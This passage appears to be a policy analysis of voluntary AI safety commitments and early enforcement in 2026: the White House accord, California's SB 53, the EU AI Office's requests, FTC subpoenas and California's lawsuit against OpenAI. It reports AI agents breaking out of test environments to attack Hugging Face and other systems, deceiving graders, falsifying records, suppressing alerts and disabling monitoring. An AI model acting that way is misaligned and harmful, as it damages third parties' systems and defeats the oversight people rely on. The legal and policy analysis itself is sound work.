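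Some of these revisions may have corrected unrealistic promises, and both companies announced them openly. But their timing and reasoning show a weakness of voluntary frameworks. A company can easily make a promise while the dangerous model is years away, then rewrite it when keeping it would start to cost money. OpenAI's clause about competitors also makes its safeguards depend partly on those of the least careful company.

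### The White House accord of 2026

President Trump and six companies announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

The accord has four commitments, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarizes. It originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on a schedule, which Stan sets out from a White House statement:

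| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | A roadmap by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team with enough authority to keep models from hacking or misusing computer systems | December 31, 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
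| Review of the company's compliance by an independent board committee | The company will "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." He also told reporters that the models' complexity made it very hard for outsiders to get into them. That difficulty is a reason to give auditors more time and access, but the schedule doesn't specify either.

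The promise of an internal team with real authority addresses a problem OpenAI had. On the day of the announcement, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but lacked the power to act on it. A new team will help only if it can stop a test or delay a release without the agreement of executives who want to go ahead.

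Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. It does worse on the other two points, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same list as OpenAI, and nothing in the schedule requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The companies also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" their controls must monitor, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

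A company could meet every deadline by appointing a small team, signing a contract with an auditor, announcing a roadmap, writing lenient standards and holding one board meeting. Outsiders would have trouble telling that company from one that did all of these things well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as only a start. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes.

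### What disclosure achieved without penalties

Disclosure has been useful even without penalties. Researchers can compare companies, as Wang and colleagues did, and a company with a low score can see what its competitors publish. The clinical trial register made a more detailed comparison possible. The Bennett Institute's public website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, ranks sponsors, lists each overdue trial and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. The institute built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. A small team at the University of Oxford can do this work because every sponsor files the same facts in the same format. AI companies' safety frameworks use different categories and thresholds, so a similar website for them would depend much more on the judgment of the people running it.

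**A company's voluntary promises can be used as evidence against it.** American consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive customers about their own practices. In 2011, the commission accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI pledge would be harder to use this way if it was vague or customers hadn't relied on it.

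Voluntary disclosure of incidents can also help people sue. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack allege violations of a California law against unauthorized computer access. They could hardly have sued if OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept quiet. When companies face no penalty for staying silent, the more honest ones bear most of the legal risk, as with New York's hiring audits.

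In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots and that autonomous models could increase the potential for harm. Companies usually prefer not to publicize such risks, but American securities law makes them liable to investors for leaving important facts out of a prospectus. The warnings are general, as is typical, but the company has a financial reason to include them, which it doesn't have for a pledge to the White House.

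**Companies also learned from one another.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has published technical reports partly to help its members keep their voluntary commitments. Six of the eight companies that generate images or sound help run a group that develops a common standard for labeling such content. The early safety frameworks also gave California lawmakers a model for SB 53. Because several companies had already produced the type of document the law requires, it was harder for others to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. This may be the most lasting effect of the Seoul commitments, since companies can't drop California's requirement to publish a framework the way they can change a voluntary one.

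### Why the record doesn't prove that penalties work

Fines might have made these companies comply, but the cases can't establish that because they include no comparison with similar companies that faced a real penalty.

Some organizations would probably have done better than others under any rule. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the promises better. Companies are more likely to sign a pledge they already mostly follow. OpenAI's high score may reflect what it would have done anyway, and Apple's low score may reflect its late signing and habit of secrecy.

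Breaches also have causes that a fine wouldn't remove. In the clinical trial study, the median sponsor that submitted results did so 59 days after the one-year deadline. That delay looks more like disorganization or a staff shortage than an attempt to hide bad results, and a reminder might work as well as a fine. But the FDA says that companies often suppress unfavorable results, and a reminder is unlikely to stop them. The totals don't show how many sponsors fall into each group.

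New York City's law was weakly enforced and unclear about what it covered. If the city had fined employers heavily, some would have posted their audits, but others might have reduced the weight of the tool's score until the law no longer applied. At least one company responded to the law by not using such tools for jobs in the city, though it used them elsewhere. That is a success only if the people who replaced the software were less biased, and the law doesn't require employers to audit them.

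Varying enforcement on purpose, as the randomized inspection studies did, would give better evidence. In March 2026, the FDA could have sent reminders about a random half of the 3,000 trials, waited three months and compared how many results arrived from each half. It could then have sent formal notices, with a real prospect of fines, to a random group of those that still hadn't reported. The difference in reporting between that group and the rest would have shown how much the threat of a penalty adds to a reminder, and the agency could have written to everyone else afterward.

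An AI regulator can't copy this design directly, because half a dozen large developers are too few to divide into groups, but it could vary what it checks within each company. Suppose each of six developers makes 50 specific promises in its framework. The regulator could choose 25 at random for each developer, announce that it will inspect those and fine any breach, and later use records to compare how well the developers kept the selected promises and the rest. It would have to exclude promises whose breach could be catastrophic from the random selection and inspect all of them. Developers might shift effort from the unannounced promises to the announced ones, which would exaggerate the effect, so the regulator should also check whether overall compliance rose.

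## The first enforcement actions against AI developers

Officials in California, Brussels and Washington started using their powers against AI developers in 2026. By early December, they had sent subpoenas and requests for information, and California had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. None had announced a fine under a law written for AI models, and California appears to have based its lawsuit on much older law.

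### What SB 53 produced in its first year

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Anyone can read a large developer's safety framework and the report it publishes with a new model. But the California Legislature exempted incident reports, and assessments of the risks of using models internally, from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on incidents, and Khari Johnson (2025) of the news site CalMatters notes that the report won't identify the models involved. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports developers have filed, if any.

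Pho reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

Even if developers filed no reports at all, that would not prove they were breaking the law, because so few events qualify as reportable. State officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. Pho adds that the law also didn't cover the incidents Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, or the hijacking of a German website in May that Reuters attributed to OpenAI's agents.

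The law's effect on frameworks is also hard to measure, because several of the largest developers had published one before any law required it. SB 53 made those documents binding. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. They say some basic choices still have to be made, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. They fairly call the law a critical first step, but the evidence has to reach the people who write policy, and the first incident report will arrive a year after the law took effect.

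ARI (2025) predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions because it provided no systematic way to verify compliance. The first public accusation did come from outside the government.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to rate "high" for cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model with that rating might help someone cause significant harm through hacking, especially if it worked automatically or at scale.

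The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires safeguards meant to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

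OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous." In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated that ability. It based this on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

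The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release.

A court would have to decide what the promise meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had kept it. The lack of a reliable test for long-range autonomy counts against the company if the framework required the safeguards unless OpenAI could rule out such autonomy, but excuses it if the framework required them only once someone had established that autonomy. American courts often interpret unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it, but they tend to interpret unclear penal laws in favor of the accused. A safety framework under SB 53 resembles both, since the company writes it and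 the state can penalize a breach. Until a court chooses between these approaches, a developer can hope to benefit from its own vague wording.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, ten months later, it had not publicly sought a penalty under SB 53 from OpenAI or anyone else. A confidential investigation may still be under way. The office may also have concluded that OpenAI's reading was reasonable, or that a case with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation wasn't worth the work.

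OpenAI's agents later deceived graders and falsified records during the July tests, the sort of behavior the disputed safeguards were supposed to prevent. Those agents ran on other models, so their behavior doesn't settle the February dispute. But it makes OpenAI's narrow interpretation look less prudent, whatever its legal merits.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

Several states reacted to the attack before California sued. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information from OpenAI. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced an investigation and a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena cites a section of Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices.

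California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September. His office served a subpoena on September 30, as it reported in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, it sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

**The complaint's caption cites two older laws but not SB 53.** The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which dates from the 1930s, and on a public nuisance section of the 1872 Civil Code. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and a breach of almost any other statute can count as one. But the complaint's introduction describes misleading statements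 and dangerous testing without mentioning SB 53. The state also requests penalties under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The state's main allegations are that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies, and that its testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. As evidence, the state cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts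 this with 27 incidents that the company had disclosed publicly.

To show that a statement was deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to prove only that it was likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI intended this or that any particular customer relied on it. The nuisance claim is harder to prove because the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. In earlier California nuisance cases against makers of lead paint, courts also looked for proof that the companies had known about the hazard, so the alert that OpenAI's staff received on June 27 and the signs of unauthorized activity in May are important. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs, but missing them would be weaker evidence of knowledge than ignoring them.

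OpenAI has not accepted the allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the company's detailed reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages that described some of the incidents in general terms.

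The argument about other laboratories has some basis. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or written instructions to restrain them. Common practice could help OpenAI argue that its testing wasn't unreasonable, but it doesn't help with the deception claim, because a company that promises close oversight must provide it even if its competitors don't.

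#### Why the state used older law

SB 53 was a poor fit for this case. The attack did not trigger the law's duty to report, and because a developer's framework under the law deals with catastrophic risks, the state would have had to show that OpenAI broke a promise about risks on that scale. Even if the state succeeded, the law's penalty clause provides for a fine but not for a court order to change how the company tests its models, which a judge can issue under the older laws.

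The penalty could also be larger, depending on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. But courts can also count the misleading statements that reached the public. In 2022, a California appeals court approved a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

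Bonta had obtained another promise from OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. He announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had negotiated concessions to ensure the company would prioritize safety. A promise to the state might be easier to enforce than a statement to the public, but the complaint's caption does not cite a breach of that promise.

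State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. He is probably right about incident reporting. The bill counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one died. The state would still have needed to show that the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.

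SB 53 is still useful despite the choice of older law. A company can often avoid a deception case by promising nothing, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which a prosecutor can then use under either law. SB 53 would be more useful to California if its incident reports covered events like this one and a judge could order a company to fix its testing.

### The AI Office's first requests

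The European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Critics thought the AI Office had already been too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the document's title was "Simple request for information," although answering it was not so simple. He founded a firm that represents developers in Europe, so he has seen the process from their side and also has an interest in companies needing advice. Before August, he found the supervisors very cooperative. The requests now show that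 the Office expects companies to have done certain work already:

- They should have checked whether their models meet the Act's definitions of general-purpose AI and systemic risk.
- They should have prepared the documentation that the Act requires and appointed a representative.
- They should have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply with what its three chapters cover.

Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55. These questions matter most for safety because they concern how a company tests and protects its most capable models. By contrast, a company can prove with a single letter that it has appointed a representative.

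By early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine as a result of these requests. In addition to its whistleblower channel, it has opened a channel for complaints from anyone and another for companies that build products on a model. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

#### From a request to a fine

A request can lead to a fine because Article 101 lets the Commission penalize developers for breaking one of the Act's duties for models, mishandling a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a corrective measure.

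The AI Office would usually start by requesting information, evaluate the model if the answers were inadequate, and ask for corrective measures before the Commission considered a fine.

The Commission doesn't have to complete every step. Suppose a developer tells the Office that its test environments have no route to the internet. Months later, its agents escape through a program that fetches software, as OpenAI's did. If the developer was at least negligent, the Commission could fine it for the incorrect answer without first deciding how much isolation Article 55 requires. The incorrect answer would be much easier to prove than inadequate safety.

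The word "simple" could mislead a company that knows EU competition law. Under that law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and unless the Commission follows up with a formal decision, it can fine the company only for an incorrect or misleading answer. The wording of Article 101 of the AI Act also penalizes failure to comply with a request, so a developer that treated the letter as optional would be taking a serious risk.

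Fines will probably still take years. The Commission has similar powers under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, in December 2025. The AI Office has fewer precedents and a harder technical subject. It might also face a dispute about whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model.

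### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is using a much older law. The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry began that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Two weeks before the confirmation, while developers were starting work on the voluntary White House accord, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the federal inquiry was likely to escalate.

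Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to the Axios article *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. The agency had not announced a complaint against either company by early December.

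Congress gave the FTC power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The agency would have little trouble proving deception by a developer that lied about how it handled customers' conversations. A case over OpenAI's statements about its test environments would be less certain, because the company could argue that people don't choose a chatbot based on how its developer isolates experiments.

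To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Hugging Face's users could not have avoided the attack, since they had no say in OpenAI's tests. The other two parts would be harder to prove. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no damage to other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The FTC would therefore have to rely largely on the injury that another such attack would be likely to cause. OpenAI could also argue that testing a model's hacking ability helps defenders.

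Courts have both supported and limited the FTC's use of this power on computer security. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the FTC could treat the hotel company Wyndham's poor cybersecurity as unfair. In 2018, another threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the FTC had told it to adopt a reasonable security program without specifying what that meant. An order to test AI models "safely" could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to name measures, such as isolating test environments or stopping a test after certain alerts.

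The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It obtains an order, and breaching it can then lead to large penalties, as it did for Facebook. This power is also poorly suited to some of the worst risks. If a foreign government stole a model's weights from a developer that had promised nothing about protecting them, the danger might be enormous, but the FTC would have to explain it as an injury to consumers.

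State consumer law has similar limits. It works best in cases that involve a product, advertising and customers, such as the lawsuit Florida filed in June against OpenAI and Altman, which alleges that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The Hugging Face attack did not involve a product, advertising or customers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released," although the company never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage.

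### What each kind of case must prove and how long it takes

The three legal routes require different evidence:

| Route | What officials must prove | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A broken promise, under SB 53 | What the framework required and that the company didn't do it | No public case ten months after the Midas Project's allegation |
| A breach of a model rule, under the EU's AI Act | That the Act covers the model and that the company, intentionally or through negligence, failed in a duty | Requests 22 days after the powers began, with no further step announced |
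| General law, in California | That OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, or that its testing unreasonably endangers the public | A lawsuit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, with no ruling |
| General law, at the FTC | A misleading claim that matters to consumers, or substantial injury that they can't avoid | Subpoenas and demands for testimony, with no complaint announced |

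A broken promise should be the easiest violation to prove if the promise is precise. The first test of SB 53 involved an imprecise one, and the dispute quickly shifted from what OpenAI had done to what its document meant. A rule on models avoids that problem by setting the duty in law, but Article 55 also uses broad terms. Companies won't be able to predict how the Commission will apply it until there are more specific standards or a few decided cases.

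General law gave California the quickest start, because a prosecutor can use it without waiting for a new office to hire staff or for legislators to foresee the event. The later stages of a case are slow. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the appeals court approved the penalty six years later. A county began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

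OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, less than five months later. A developer that releases an important model every four months will release about 18 during a six-year case. By the end of the case, an order to withdraw the model that prompted it would achieve nothing. An order about the company's practices, such as how it isolates tests and responds to alerts, would still be useful because it would apply to each new model.

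California could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. When a law specifically authorizes injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if the state shows that it will probably win, though the company can try to rebut this. The state would need to show that the danger continues despite OpenAI's new safeguards. According to Boone, Bonta points to OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

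Any company can also settle, and a developer that wants to sell shares or win government contracts may accept inspections to end the uncertainty, even if it expects to win in court. The possibility of a settlement makes a fast lawsuit more useful than one would expect from the average length of a trial, although the outcome then depends partly on how badly the company needs to settle.

### Which changes enforcement explains

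Most of OpenAI's new safeguards are better explained by the attack itself than by enforcement. On August 26, the company said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. This was two days after Alabama announced its subpoena and the AI Office sent its first requests, and before Bonta announced his investigation. By then, OpenAI had been investigating the attack for weeks. It also had strong reasons to act, since its agents had taken over parts of its research systems and embarrassed it in front of its customers. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but the timing gives no reason to credit any particular official.

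OpenAI's position on regulation changed too. Pho reports that its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but publicly called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. The attack is again the obvious cause, though OpenAI may also have expected tougher rules and wanted to help write them.

Some changes come from the law itself rather than from enforcement. A foreign developer has little reason to appoint a representative in the EU except that the AI Act requires it. SB 53 may also explain why OpenAI clarified its framework in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The clarification came before the Midas Project complained, and a company has more reason to publish its interpretation of its framework when the framework is legally binding. But OpenAI had often explained its safety decisions in such reports before 2026, so it might have published the clarification without the law.

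Investigators more clearly deserve credit for some of the new information. According to Pho, OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered 18 days and did not assess whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A subpoena's scope doesn't require the company's agreement. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control, roughly three times the number it had made public. Some of the difference may come from different definitions of an incident, and the state says it still lacks details about most of the incidents. A judge can now order OpenAI to produce the records with those details as evidence in the lawsuit.
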